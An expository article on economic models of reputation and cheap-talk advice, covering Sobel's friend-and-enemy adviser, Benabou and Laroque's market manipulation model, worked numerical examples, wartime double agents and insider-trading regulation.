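# Reputation and expert advice: when concern for reputation makes advice informative or empty

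## What is an adviser's reputation, and when does advice carry information?

Economists model expert advice to study a common situation in which an adviser knows something useful, but the person who has to act on it cannot tell how far to trust her. She may have motives of her own, or she may know less than she claims. Her listener forms a view of her from what she tells him, and her awareness of this affects what she says.

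Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of an investor who must decide how much to put into a risky asset. His financial adviser has some idea of how the asset will perform. She may want him to do well, or she may hold too much of the asset and want to unload it on him. Suppose that either way she wants him to trust her next year too. If she is dishonest, this gives her a reason to tell the truth now, because a bad tip would ruin her chance to profit more from misleading him later. If she is honest, it may make her reluctant to recommend the asset even when she thinks well of it, because a dishonest adviser would also say "buy". Most of the work on this subject tries to establish whether the desire to be trusted will lead advisers to tell the truth or to withhold it.

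### Cheap talk and babbling

In these models, the *state* ω is the fact that matters for the decision. Here it is 1 if the stock will rise and 0 if it will fall. Before hearing any advice, the listener assigns probability q, his *prior*, to the high state (ω = 1). The adviser has private evidence about the state, her *signal* s, which is also 0 or 1 and matches the state with probability γ. With γ = 0.8, the signal is wrong one time in five. She then sends a *message* m, which may differ from her signal, and the listener acts. In Morris's version, he picks a number a and loses (a − ω)², so his best choice is the probability he assigns to the high state after hearing the message.

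Advice is *cheap talk* when the listener cannot verify it and it affects the adviser and the listener only through what the listener infers from it. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm that can put a new employee, Sally, into a demanding job or an easy one. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she will tell the truth about her ability and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able in either case, and the firm learns nothing from the claim. Sobel (2007), in lecture slides also titled *Cheap Talk*, gives a general condition for cheap talk to be informative, which is that advisers with different information must want different things from the listener. Otherwise they will all say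 whatever gets them what they all want.

An *equilibrium* in these models consists of a strategy for the adviser, a strategy for the listener, and the listener's beliefs. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and the listener forms beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to the adviser's actual strategy. Advisers with different signals or motives *pool* when they send the same message and *reveal* when they send different ones. Much of what follows concerns equilibria that combine the two.

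There is always a *babbling equilibrium*, in which advice carries no information. Suppose the investor ignores the adviser. With q = 1/2, he chooses a = 1/2 whatever she says. Since her words make no difference, the adviser may as well choose them by tossing a coin, whether she is honest or not. Her words then have no connection with the stock, so the investor is right to ignore them, and neither has any reason to change. This remains an equilibrium when the adviser cares about her reputation. Honest and dishonest advisers choose their words in the same way, so the investor learns nothing about her honesty from what she says, and she cannot improve her reputation by saying one thing rather than another.

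Farrell and Rabin call babbling absurd in cases like the one where Sally has no reason to lie. People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems right as a description of people, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't exclude babbling. Theorists therefore ask whether there is also an *informative equilibrium*, in which the listener learns something about the state. If there isn't, the advice is empty, however much the adviser knows.

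Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, give the standard answer for an adviser with a known bias. She can credibly convey only a coarse version of what she knows: she divides the range of possible states into intervals and reports which one contains the true state. A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple case. The state is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the listener wants his action to equal the state, and the adviser wants it to equal the state plus a bias β. In equilibrium with two messages, she says "low" when the state is below 1/2 − 2β and "high" when it is above. If β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the listener responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. When the state is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants an action of 0.4, which is halfway between these responses, so she is indifferent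 between the messages. When the state is lower, she would still like to exaggerate a little, but saying "high" would raise the action too far. As β grows, the cutoff falls, and once β reaches 1/4 the only equilibrium is "babbling", in which her messages carry no information. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such interval equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

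### Reputation as a probability

Unlike the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model, the investor does not know exactly how biased his adviser is, so her reputation matters. In models of reputation, an adviser's *reputation*, λ, is the probability that the listener currently assigns to her being the good type. It changes when he hears or sees something that a good adviser would produce more or less often than a bad one.

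Suppose the investor starts at λ = 0.6 and thinks the stock equally likely to rise or fall. Suppose also that he expects a good adviser to report her signal and a bad one to say "buy" regardless. A good adviser will then say "buy" half the time and a bad one all the time. By Bayes' rule, his new probability after hearing a message m is

λ′ = λ·P(m | good) / [λ·P(m | good) + (1 − λ)·P(m | bad)].

After "buy", the formula puts the probability that the adviser is good at 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. After "sell", the probability is 1, since a bad adviser never says "sell". In most of the models, the listener later learns whether the stock rose and then uses the joint probability of the message and the outcome in the same formula.

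The investor expects to hear "buy" with probability 0.7 and "sell" with probability 0.3, so the average of the adviser's two possible reputations is 0.7 × (0.3/0.7) + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6, the same as her reputation before she spoke. The result holds for any numbers because the denominator in Bayes' rule is the overall probability of the message. Weighting each new reputation by that probability cancels the denominator, which leaves λ times the sum of P(m | good) over all messages, and that sum is 1. A listener who understands the adviser's strategy therefore cannot expect to think better of her after the conversation than he does before it.

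This average covers both good and bad advisers. A good adviser says "buy" half the time, so her expected reputation is 0.5 × 0.43 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.71. A bad adviser always ends at 0.43. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove more generally that the probability a Bayesian gives to the true possibility rises or stays the same on average. Their example is a die that may be slightly loaded. If it is loaded, an observer who starts with a probability of 0.1 for that possibility will have an average probability of 0.10064 after one throw. So good advisers gain reputation on average at the expense of bad ones, by an amount that depends on how much their advice differs.

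An adviser can still be tempted to manipulate her reputation. In the example, if a bad adviser unexpectedly said "sell", her reputation would rise from 0.6 to 1, because the investor would take the message as proof of honesty. But if bad advisers did this regularly, the investor would know, and "sell" would no longer prove honesty. If they said "sell" half the time, as good advisers do, an adviser's reputation would stay at 0.6 whichever message she sent. Advisers' wish to look good can therefore change what every type of adviser says without raising their average reputation.

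### Where the idea of types comes from

Economists began treating reputation as a probability in response to a puzzle about chain stores, which Reinhard Selten posed in the 1970s. A monopolist operates in many towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to enter. Fighting a rival costs the monopolist more than sharing the market with it. In the last town he has no later rivals to deter, so he will not fight. Everyone can foresee this, so he has no reason to fight in the town before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. The rival therefore enters even in the first town and he gives way, although common sense suggests that he should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

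Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, avoided the puzzle by adding a little doubt. Their rivals give some small probability to the monopolist being "strong", meaning that he gains from a fight; otherwise he is "weak" and has the payoffs in Selten's story. A weak monopolist can now profit from being mistaken for a strong one. In their worked example, a rival who enters gains 1/2 if the monopolist gives way and loses 1/2 if he fights. The monopolist's reputation, the probability rivals give to his being strong, starts at 1/10. This keeps them all out while at least four towns remain. With three to go, a rival enters. A weak monopolist then fights with probability 1/3, and if the rivals see a fight, his reputation rises by Bayes' rule from 1/10 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 1/4. Even a starting probability of 1/1,000 deters entry while more than ten towns remain.

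The strong monopolist has preferences, though unusual ones. Other models use a *commitment type*, a player who follows a fixed rule whatever the incentives. A *strategic type* chooses each move to maximise a payoff. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath 2007) describes an early commitment type from the same year as the monopolist model, in which Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Wilson let each player in a repeated prisoners' dilemma suspect the other of mechanically copying the last move made against him. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson 2013) points out that the distinction between the two types is not sharp, because a modeller can always write down payoffs that make following the fixed rule optimal. The choice still matters for advice, because a modeller who assumes that good advisers always tell the truth can study only how reputation affects bad ones.

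The chain store also differs from the financial adviser in that a weak monopolist loses money immediately when he fights, which is part of what makes fighting impressive. An adviser gives up nothing just by saying one thing rather than another. If anything restrains her, it must be the effect of her words on what the listener believes and does, today or later.

### Reputation for motives and reputation for ability

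So far λ has been the probability that the adviser means well. A listener may instead be unsure whether she knows anything. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study this second kind of reputation alone. In their simplest example, an adviser of *ability* t receives a signal that matches the state with probability (1 + t)/2, so t = 0 means guessing and t = 1 means certainty. Suppose an able adviser has t = 0.8 and is right 90 per cent of the time, a weak one has t = 0.2 and is right 60 per cent of the time, and the listener thinks the two equally likely. If she reports her signal honestly and proves right, his probability that she is able rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If she proves wrong, it falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. She will be right three times in four, so his probability is still 0.5 on average.

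A listener who worries about an adviser's motives looks at which way the advice leans, since he suspects that a bad adviser leans towards "buy", while one who worries about her ability compares the advice with what happened. The adviser usually knows more about her motives than about her ability. She knows whether she has stock to unload, but in Ottaviani and Sørensen's basic model she is as uncertain of her ability as the listener is.

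An adviser who cares only about looking able can give informative advice because the listener later sees the state. An adviser whose signal points up thinks "buy" is more likely to prove right than an adviser whose signal points down does, so the same message carries a different risk for each of them. If the listener never saw the state, such advisers would be like the Sally who wants the demanding job regardless. They would all want the listener to think highly of them, whatever their signals, and by Sobel's condition their talk should then be empty.

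An adviser may value her reputation for its own sake, as people value esteem, or because it brings fees and reappointment. Or she may value it only because it gives her later advice more weight. Morris's main example is a social scientist who advises a policy maker on affirmative action and expects to advise him on other matters afterwards. She shares his aims and does not care what he thinks of her as a person. She still has a reason to protect her reputation, because he will discount her later advice if he comes to think she is a racist. With this instrumental motive, the modeller does not have to decide how much the adviser cares about her reputation, because the value of future advice determines it.

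### The families of models

These choices produce five main families of models:

- In Joel Sobel's model of 1985, a listener repeatedly consults an adviser who is either a truthful friend or an enemy with opposed interests.
- Roland Benabou and Guy Laroque's model of 1992 keeps that conflict but gives the adviser noisy signals, so that an honest adviser can be wrong.
- Morris lets the good adviser choose her messages too, and sets beside her a bad adviser who always wants a higher action.
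- Ottaviani and Sørensen drop bias and give the adviser a single aim, to look well informed.
- Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki's model of 2003 concerns an expert who serves a succession of customers, each of whom can decline to hire her.

Researchers commonly divide this work into "good" and "bad" reputation. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects*, for instance, put Ely and Välimäki's paper under "bad". Reputation is good when the adviser's wish to look trustworthy or able leads her to tell the listener more than she otherwise would, and bad when the same wish destroys information or trade. A *bad reputation effect* is therefore not the same as a low λ, and even an adviser whom everybody trusts may cause such an effect.

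## Why would a hostile adviser tell the truth?

If a listener knew that his adviser wanted him to fail, he would ignore her. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers a listener who cannot observe his adviser's motives and can judge her only by what she does. She becomes credible by repeatedly giving him accurate and valuable information. This gives even a hostile adviser a reason to be accurate, until she can gain more by deceiving him than by keeping his trust.

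The adviser is either a *friend*, who shares the listener's aims, or an *enemy*, who has opposite ones. She knows the state perfectly, and after each decision the listener finds out whether she told the truth. Some decisions matter more than others. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) describes the stakes in the version with advice as drawn at random each period.

A friend always tells the truth and never makes a mistake, so one false report proves that the adviser is an enemy. If friends could be honestly wrong, some doubt would remain. From then on her advice is worthless. She would lie if the listener leaned towards believing her and tell the truth if he leaned towards disbelieving her, because a truth he disbelieves misleads him as much as a lie he believes. When the two states are equally likely, the only equilibrium left is babbling, in which she tells the truth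 half the time.

An enemy can therefore exploit the listener's trust only once, so she must choose when. If today's decision is minor and bigger ones are likely to follow, a lie would gain her little and forfeit a larger gain later, so she tells the truth to build her reputation. She lies when today's decision is large compared with anything she expects later. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, summarize Sobel's argument for political scientists, writing that an enemy behaves like a friend to increase her future opportunities, and that partnerships last until someone exploits the other's trust.

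### A two-period illustration

We can calculate the trade-off exactly in a small example, which is not Sobel's own model. There are two periods, with stakes y1 and y2. In each period the state ω is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a friend reports it truthfully, and the listener picks the action a equal to his probability that the state is 1. The enemy's payoff is the listener's squared error, (a − ω)², times the stakes.

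In the last period the enemy has no reputation left to protect. Suppose she always lies. The listener believes her report with probability λ, so his action is a distance λ from the truth, and she earns λ² per unit of stakes. Telling the truth would earn her (1 − λ)², which is less if λ is above 1/2. If λ is below 1/2, an enemy who always lied would make her reports more likely false than true. The listener would lean against them, and she would do better with the truth. In equilibrium she then lies just often enough to leave him at a = 1/2, and she earns 1/4. The value of her reputation in the last period is therefore

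V(λ) = max(1/4, λ²).

An exposed enemy also earns 1/4, so a reputation is worth something to her only if it is above one half.

Now let p be the probability that an enemy lies in the first period. The listener expects a false report with probability d = (1 − λ)p, and his action is a distance d from whatever she reports. If she tells the truth, she earns d² now, and by Bayes' rule her reputation rises to λ′ = λ/(1 − d). If she lies, she earns (1 − d)² now and 1/4 later. She is indifferent when

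y1(1 − d)² + y2/4 = y1d² + y2V(λ′).

Since (1 − d)² − d² equals 1 − 2d, this simplifies, for λ′ above 1/2, to

y1(1 − 2d) = y2(λ′² − 1/4).

The left side is what she gains today by lying, and the right side is what she loses tomorrow as a result. Unless one period matters much more than the other, she has to be indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If the listener expected every enemy to lie, she would want to tell the truth, because a truthful report would prove she was a friend. But she would want to lie if he expected no enemy to do so, because he would then believe anything.

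With λ = 0.6 and equal stakes, the solution is d = 0.279, so an enemy lies with probability 0.279/0.4, or about 70 per cent. A truthful report raises her reputation to 0.6/0.721 = 0.832. A lie gains her 1 − 0.558 = 0.442 in the first decision and loses her 0.832² − 0.25 = 0.442 in the second. If the second decision matters three times as much as the first, d falls to 0.142 and she lies about 35 per cent of the time.

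If she never lied in the first period, d would be 0 and her reputation would stay at 0.6. A lie would then gain her y1 and lose her 0.11 × y2, so she always tells the truth in that period if y2 is more than about nine times y1. She always lies if y2 is less than about 0.27 times y1, because she then has too little to gain in the second period to make protecting her reputation worthwhile.

| Second-period stakes ÷ first-period stakes | Chance that an enemy lies in period 1 | Reputation after a true report | Listener's average squared error in period 1 | Listener's average squared error in period 2 |
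|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 |

If the listener hired a new adviser for each decision, none of them would have a reputation to protect, and his average error would be 0.24 every time, compared with 0.25 with no advice. He does better by keeping the same adviser, but when he benefits depends on the stakes. If the second decision is ten times as important as the first, he gets perfect advice on the first but learns nothing about who gave it, since an enemy would have said the same. If the second decision is minor, enemies reveal themselves in the first, so he knows before the second whether his adviser is an enemy.

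With equal stakes, he gains only when the adviser is a friend. His errors with a friend add up to 0.11 over the two periods, compared with 0.32 if he hired a new friend each time, because he can now rely more heavily on her advice. With an enemy, they add up to 0.77, slightly more than the 0.72 he would face with two new enemies. An enemy who waits to betray him therefore does more harm than one who lies at every opportunity, but he accepts this because he can't get the benefit of trusting friends without it.

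When λ is below 1/2, an enemy cannot always tell the truth in the first period and wait until the second to lie. If every enemy did this, a true report would leave her reputation unchanged, and a reputation below 1/2 is worth nothing to her in the second period. A true report can raise her reputation only if some enemies lie in the first period, however large the later stakes. With λ = 0.3 and equal stakes in both periods, an enemy lies in the first with probability 2/3, and a true report raises her reputation to 0.56.

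### Trust over a longer relationship

Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, solve a longer game of this kind, which they designed for the laboratory. It has twenty periods, and the fifth counts five times as much as any other. One adviser in five is a friend, and the rest want the listener's errors to be as large as possible. In the game's only equilibrium, an enemy who has not yet lied does so with probability 0.48 in the first period, 0.46 in the second, 0.39 in the third, 0.20 in the fourth and 1 in the fifth.

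These figures imply that the reputation of an adviser who keeps telling the truth rises from 0.20 to 0.33, then to 0.47, 0.59 and 0.65. It rises with each true report because some enemies would have lied. Lies become rarer as the important period approaches because an enemy with a clean record has more to lose. The indifference condition from the two-period example holds here between each period and the next. In the fourth period, an enemy who lies gains 1 − 2 × 0.083 = 0.83 and loses 5 × (0.646² − 0.25), which is also about 0.83.

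She lies in the fifth period because she would lose more by waiting than she would gain. The listener knows that every enemy will have lied by the end of that period, so if she told the truth once more, he would trust her completely. But she could use that trust for only one lie in an ordinary period, which would be worth 0.75 more to her than being an exposed enemy, and she would have given up about 1.46 to get it. So she lies when the decision is most important and the listener trusts her more than in any earlier period.

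Only about 14 per cent of enemies tell the truth for four periods and then lie in the fifth. The others have exposed themselves by then. If the fifth period counts ten times as much as the others, the share rises to 18 per cent. If only one adviser in ten is a friend, it falls to about 7.5 per cent, because a clean record then earns less trust and is less valuable.

A reputation can also stay the same for a long time. Salonen and Wiberg give an example about hiring rather than advice, adapted from Kreps and Wilson's chain store. In each of five periods, a board chooses between an able candidate and a mediocre one who is worth 0.5 to it. The able candidate is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite one, and the board thinks there is a 1/3 probability that he shares its views. A disloyal candidate, who doesn't share them, still follows the board's policy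 for the first three periods because he values the job. Since both types behave alike, the board benefits from his service but learns nothing about his loyalty, and its probability stays at 1/3. In the fourth period the disloyal type follows the board's policy only half the time, so if the board sees its policy followed, the probability rises to (1/3)/(1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2. In the fifth period he does what he likes.

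### Double agents

The standard examples come from spying. Ettinger and Jehiel recount that during the Second World War the Germans gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept it transmitting to Moscow. At first they sent accurate and even important information, presumably to keep Moscow's trust until they could mislead it at a key moment. The scheme did not quite work. According to an earlier version of the paper, Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, told Moscow who was controlling the transmitters.

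Britain did the same to Germany with more success. The Twenty Committee, led by the Oxford don J. C. Masterman, ran German agents under British control. Its first instructions, quoted by HistoryNet, were to give these agents enough accurate information to keep the enemy's confidence. In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, Masterman describes how the British used the agents' messages to deceive the German army about the D-Day landings, when the stakes were very high. The army expected the landings in the Pas de Calais, not Normandy.

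Successes like this are probably not typical. In the equilibrium that Ettinger and Jehiel compute, most enemies expose themselves over something minor, and people don't write books about those cases. The same logic applies in everyday settings. Ettinger and Jehiel retell a story by the psychologist Robert Cialdini about a waiter called Vincent, who would advise the first guest in a large party against the starter she had picked and suggest a cheaper one. This seemed to show the guests that he was on their side, and he then recommended the most expensive wine.

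In a related model by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the target knows that he faces an adversary but not whether she has a secret source of information about him. If she does, she waits a while before acting on what she knows so that she appears ignorant, which leads him to act more openly. She too gives up small gains now for a larger one later, but she does so by building a reputation for ignorance.

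### Long-term arrangements without contracts

Sobel presents his theory as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. In the two-period example, nobody could write a contract that punished the adviser for bad intentions, but she behaves better if she expects the listener to consult her again. He has a reason to do so because he can learn something about her from her record. If either of them expected the relationship to end after one decision, his average error would return to 0.24.

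The same paper also models loans, with the lender choosing the stakes. According to Hua and Watson, the borrower may be a friend or an enemy and decides whether to invest the money or default, and in equilibrium the loans grow gradually. Hua and Watson explain the problem with raising the stakes quickly through the example of an employer who is unsure of a new worker. The employer would like a bad worker to reveal himself on a small project, but if the stakes will soon rise, a bad worker will behave well and wait for a large one. In their own model, a principal chooses the size of each project, and the agent's private gain from betrayal grows with it. The projects start small and grow gradually to full size, and cooperation is possible whatever the principal initially believes about the agent. A patient listener who can choose which questions to ask first therefore has some protection against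 Sobel's enemy.

A different theory of repeated advice relies on punishment. The listener believes the adviser until she lies and then never listens to her again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) points out a weakness in this strategy when advice is repeated infinitely and the adviser is the listener's only source of information. After a lie, the two may both prefer to forget it and start again, and since they can talk freely, nothing stops them from agreeing to do so. An adviser who foresees this has less to fear from lying, and the equilibria that survive this objection give the listener less than the best he could otherwise get. Sobel's enemy cannot regain trust this way, because the listener has learned who she is and any agreement that helped her would hurt him.

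### The friend's honesty

The main objection to this account is that it assumes the friend is always honest. Every figure in the example depends on that assumption. The listener treats one lie as proof of hostility, and trusts the adviser more after each true report, only because he is sure that a friend would never lie. Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge this in their 2016 version, where the benevolent adviser is a commitment type, meaning one who is assumed always to tell the truth. In the laboratory, a machine plays that part.

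The assumption that the friend tells the truth is harmless in the two-period example, because she would do so even if she were free to lie. Lying would mislead the listener today and lose his trust for tomorrow, and she wants neither. But honesty is easy for her in this example because she is never wrong and the enemy has no favourite message, so the truth never makes her sound like an enemy. Honesty is harder for Morris's financial adviser, who may sound dishonest when she truthfully says "buy".

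## What changes when honest advisers can be wrong?

Sobel's enemy can deceive the listener only once, because a friend never makes a false report. Real forecasters, however, are often wrong. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's game to advisers with noisy private information. These advisers are company insiders and market "gurus", who can make a false announcement and then trade on the price movement it causes. They find that an opportunist can do this repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

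### Announcing and trading

The listeners are now the other investors in a market. An asset is worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The adviser receives a signal that matches the value with probability γ and publicly announces "high" or "low". Investors revise their estimate of the asset's value, which moves its price, and she trades at the new price. Then the value becomes public, investors compare it with her announcement, and the game repeats with a new asset. An honest adviser always reports her signal. An opportunist announces whatever brings her the largest trading profits over time. Gelsomini, in *Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders*, points out that the adviser's trades have a negligible effect on the price, so she can move it only through her announcements.

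A simple version shows what she gains from lying. Suppose investors don't mind risk, so that the price equals the probability they give to the high value. Let p again be the probability that an opportunist lies, and d = (1 − λ)p the probability that an announcement misreports the signal. After "high", the price is

γ(1 − d) + (1 − γ)d = γ − (2γ − 1)d,

and after "low" it is 1 minus this. Take γ = 3/4, λ = 0.6 and an opportunist who always lies, so that d = 0.4. The price is then 0.55 after "high" and 0.45 after "low". An opportunist with a high signal thinks the asset is worth 0.75 on average. If she announces "high" and buys a share at 0.55, she expects to make 0.20. If she announces "low" and buys at 0.45, she expects to make 0.30. In general a lie gains her (2γ − 1)(1 − 2d) per share, which is large when investors trust her and zero when they think her as likely to lie as not.

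An insider with good news could make still more by selling before she speaks. Klumpp (2006), in *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders*, describes the full scheme. The insider sells the asset short, announces bad news, buys back at the lower price, and then buys more and waits for the good news to come out.

If there were just one round, investors could learn from an announcement only if they thought the adviser was more likely than not to be honest. An announcement by a known opportunist would not move the price, although she could still buy the asset at 0.5 when she expects it to be worth 0.75.

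### What a wrong announcement proves

When the asset's value comes out, investors can see whether the announcement was correct, but they never see the signal behind it. An honest adviser's announcements are correct three times in four. Those of an opportunist who always misreports are correct one time in four, when her signal was itself wrong. By Bayes' rule, a correct announcement raises a reputation of 0.6 to

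0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82,

and a wrong one lowers it to

0.6 × 0.25 / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.15/0.45 = 1/3.

With perfect information, these figures would be 1 and 0. Here each correct announcement triples the odds that she is honest, and each wrong one divides them by three. No number of errors brings the odds to zero, so a later correct announcement always restores some of her lost reputation. After four announcements, about a quarter of these constant liars have a reputation at least as good as when they started.

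An opportunist who mixes truth with lies is harder to detect, because her record looks more like an honest adviser's. If she misreports half her signals, she is right half the time, and a wrong announcement lowers her reputation only to 0.43. The table compares three fixed rates of lying. It assumes that investors know how often an opportunist lies and are unsure only whether this adviser is an opportunist.

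| Share of signals an opportunist misreports | Reputation after a correct announcement | Reputation after a wrong one | First price after "high" | Announcements before an opportunist's reputation falls to about 0.05 | Lies told by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.55 | about 6 | 6 |
| Half | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.65 | about 25 | 12 |
| One in five | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.71 | about 140 | 28 |

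The opportunist who lies at the lowest rate tells the most lies before investors see through her, and each of her early lies moves the price further. But she waits longer between lies, which matters if she is impatient.

*WSJ Article on Executive Stock Sales Following Guidance*, from the law firm Cooley, cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that found 1,468 cases since 2005 in which a company raised its earnings guidance and then lowered it within 120 days. In 755 of them, insiders sold shares between the two changes. Some of those insiders may have known that bad news was coming, and others may have believed a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Outsiders cannot use these data to tell the two groups apart. Liars seem to understand that this ambiguity protects them. *The Way People Lie in Markets* reports a laboratory experiment in which reputation reduced the lies that investors could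 detect afterwards but not the ones that experts could deny.

### When an opportunist lies

Noise in an adviser's signal reduces the expected damage to her reputation from lying in two ways. An error damages her reputation less, and a lie doesn't always produce an error, since her signal may have been wrong. If her signal is correct with probability γ, lying lowers the chance that her announcement proves correct from γ to 1 − γ, a drop of only 2γ − 1.

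Both effects appear in a two-period version of the trading example, in which she can trade y1 shares in the first period and y2 in the second. In the last period her expected profit per share is (2γ − 1)W(λ), where W(λ) is the larger of λ and 1/2. Let λ⁺ and λ⁻ be her reputation after a correct and a wrong first announcement. She is indifferent between lying and telling the truth in the first period when

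y1(1 − 2d) = y2(2γ − 1)[W(λ⁺) − W(λ⁻)].

As with Sobel's enemy, this balances today's gain from lying against tomorrow's expected loss, here with both sides divided by 2γ − 1. Starting from a reputation of 0.6, the solutions are:

| Second-period trade ÷ first-period trade | Chance that an opportunist lies in period 1, perfect signals | Same, with γ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 100% |
| 3 | 42% | 77% |
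| 10 | 0% | 30% |

The figure in the last column never reaches zero, however large the second trade is. If investors expected opportunists always to tell the truth, they would blame every error on bad luck, so an opportunist could lie without hurting her reputation. With perfect signals, the same lie would reveal her as an opportunist.

The two cases differ most when the adviser's reputation is very high, for example 0.95, and the second trade is three times as large as the first. With perfect signals, an opportunist always tells the truth in the first period, because one lie would destroy a valuable reputation, but with γ = 3/4 she always lies. Investors believe her, so the price moves almost as far as it would for a proven honest adviser, and if the announcement turns out wrong, they still give her a reputation of 0.86. The same reasoning should hold in a longer relationship, since people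 who are nearly certain of someone's honesty will blame a single mistake on bad luck. An adviser with an excellent record is therefore very informative on average, because she is probably honest, but an opportunist has the most reason to lie when she has such a record.

At the other extreme, an adviser whose reputation is below 1/3 cannot raise it above 1/2 with one correct announcement, so she gains nothing from honesty in the two-period example. With more periods, she could rebuild her reputation over several announcements and would have some reason to tell the truth more often.

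Honest advisers can lose credibility too. If opportunists always lie, a quarter of honest advisers will make a wrong first announcement through bad luck alone, and their reputation will fall from 0.6 to 1/3. If only one period remains, investors will then ignore them.

### The long run

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, note that in Benabou and Laroque's model the adviser eventually reveals her type in any *Markov perfect* equilibrium, meaning one in which the past affects behaviour only through her current reputation. If she is an opportunist, the probability investors assign to her being honest approaches zero but never reaches it, so she eventually loses her reputation even though she is never fully found out.

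As just explained, there is some chance in every period that an opportunist will lie. Her record must therefore differ statistically from an honest adviser's, if only slightly. Investors who watch for long enough will detect the difference, and the probability they assign to her being honest can settle between 0 and 1 only if the two types end up behaving alike.

Cripps and colleagues prove a more general result about a long-lived player facing a succession of short-lived players who observe her actions imperfectly. She cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew her type. As beliefs settle, any one observation changes them less, so a single small deviation does her almost no harm. She therefore keeps deviating, and the deviations add up until they expose her. This can take a very long time, as the 140 announcements in the earlier table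 suggest, and an opportunist may have made most of her money by then.

The result also depends on the adviser's type staying fixed. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing the uncertainty, such as a type that changes at random. Suppose that a company has a 10 per cent chance each year of appointing a new spokesman, that a new spokesman is honest with probability 0.6, and that investors cannot see the change. Investors must then start each year believing there is at least a 0.06 probability that the current spokesman is honest, however bad the record. A run of correct announcements can therefore restore the company's credibility, and manipulation can start again.

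### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Benabou and Laroque conclude that when outsiders cannot easily verify whether an announcement is truthful, restrictions on insider trading may be needed to protect the information in prices. In their model an opportunist lies only to profit from trading, so she would have no reason to lie if she could not trade. In the one-round example with λ = 0.6, the average squared gap between the price and the asset's value is 0.2475 when opportunists lie, barely better than the 0.25 with no announcement. If every adviser reported her signal, the gap would fall to 0.1875.

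Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2021), in *Informed Trading and Its Regulation*, describe the usual trade-off. Trading on information that is not yet in the price makes prices more accurate, which helps direct capital to good uses, but it also makes markets less liquid. Accuracy is therefore normally a reason to let informed people trade, but Benabou and Laroque show that it can become a reason not to if the same people also make announcements. Their model can't be used to weigh these effects against each other, because insiders' trades don't move prices in it. It includes the harm from false announcements but leaves out the accuracy that the trades themselves might add.

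Later models also find cases in which insiders who trade have reason to be truthful. In Klumpp's model, insiders can trade both before and after they speak, and none of them is honest by nature. If there are enough insiders, and few enough people trading for unrelated reasons, there is an equilibrium in which each insider buys on a high signal, sells on a low one, and reports the signal truthfully, even in a single round. Suppose 101 insiders each have a signal that is right three times in four. If the asset is good, "high" reports will outnumber "low" ones by about 50, which puts the odds at roughly 3⁵⁰ to 1, and one false report would change them only by a factor of nine. Since no insider can create a false price alone, her best option is to trade in the direction of her signal and then push the price slightly further that way. She will still exaggerate how sure she is, so investors can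 believe the direction of her signal but not the strength she claims for it.

A single unbiased rival may also make advice more honest. Sette (2007), in *Competition and Opportunistic Advice of Financial Analysts*, models an analyst whose bank is selling a company's shares and who gains if investors buy them. When an analyst without this conflict may cover the same company, a false "buy" is less likely to succeed because the other analyst may contradict it, so the conflicted analyst tells the truth more often. Sette found that analysts at the bank leading the sale were more optimistic when no outside analyst covered the stock, using recommendations on newly listed American companies from 1995 to 2002.

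In Gelsomini's model, one trader's announcements can be informative without the assumption that she might be honest. Unlike in Benabou and Laroque's model, the asset can have more than two possible values. Suppose an insider knows that it is worth 0.6. She buys at 0.5 and truthfully announces good news. Investors don't know how good the news is, and the price jumps to 0.75. She can then sell what she bought at a profit, sell short, and gain again when the price falls to 0.6. The price can't overshoot in this way in Benabou and Laroque's model, because it always lies between the two possible values, 0 and 1. If investors ignore an insider for a time after she misleads them, and she cares enough about later profits, she does better by telling the truth when she has information.

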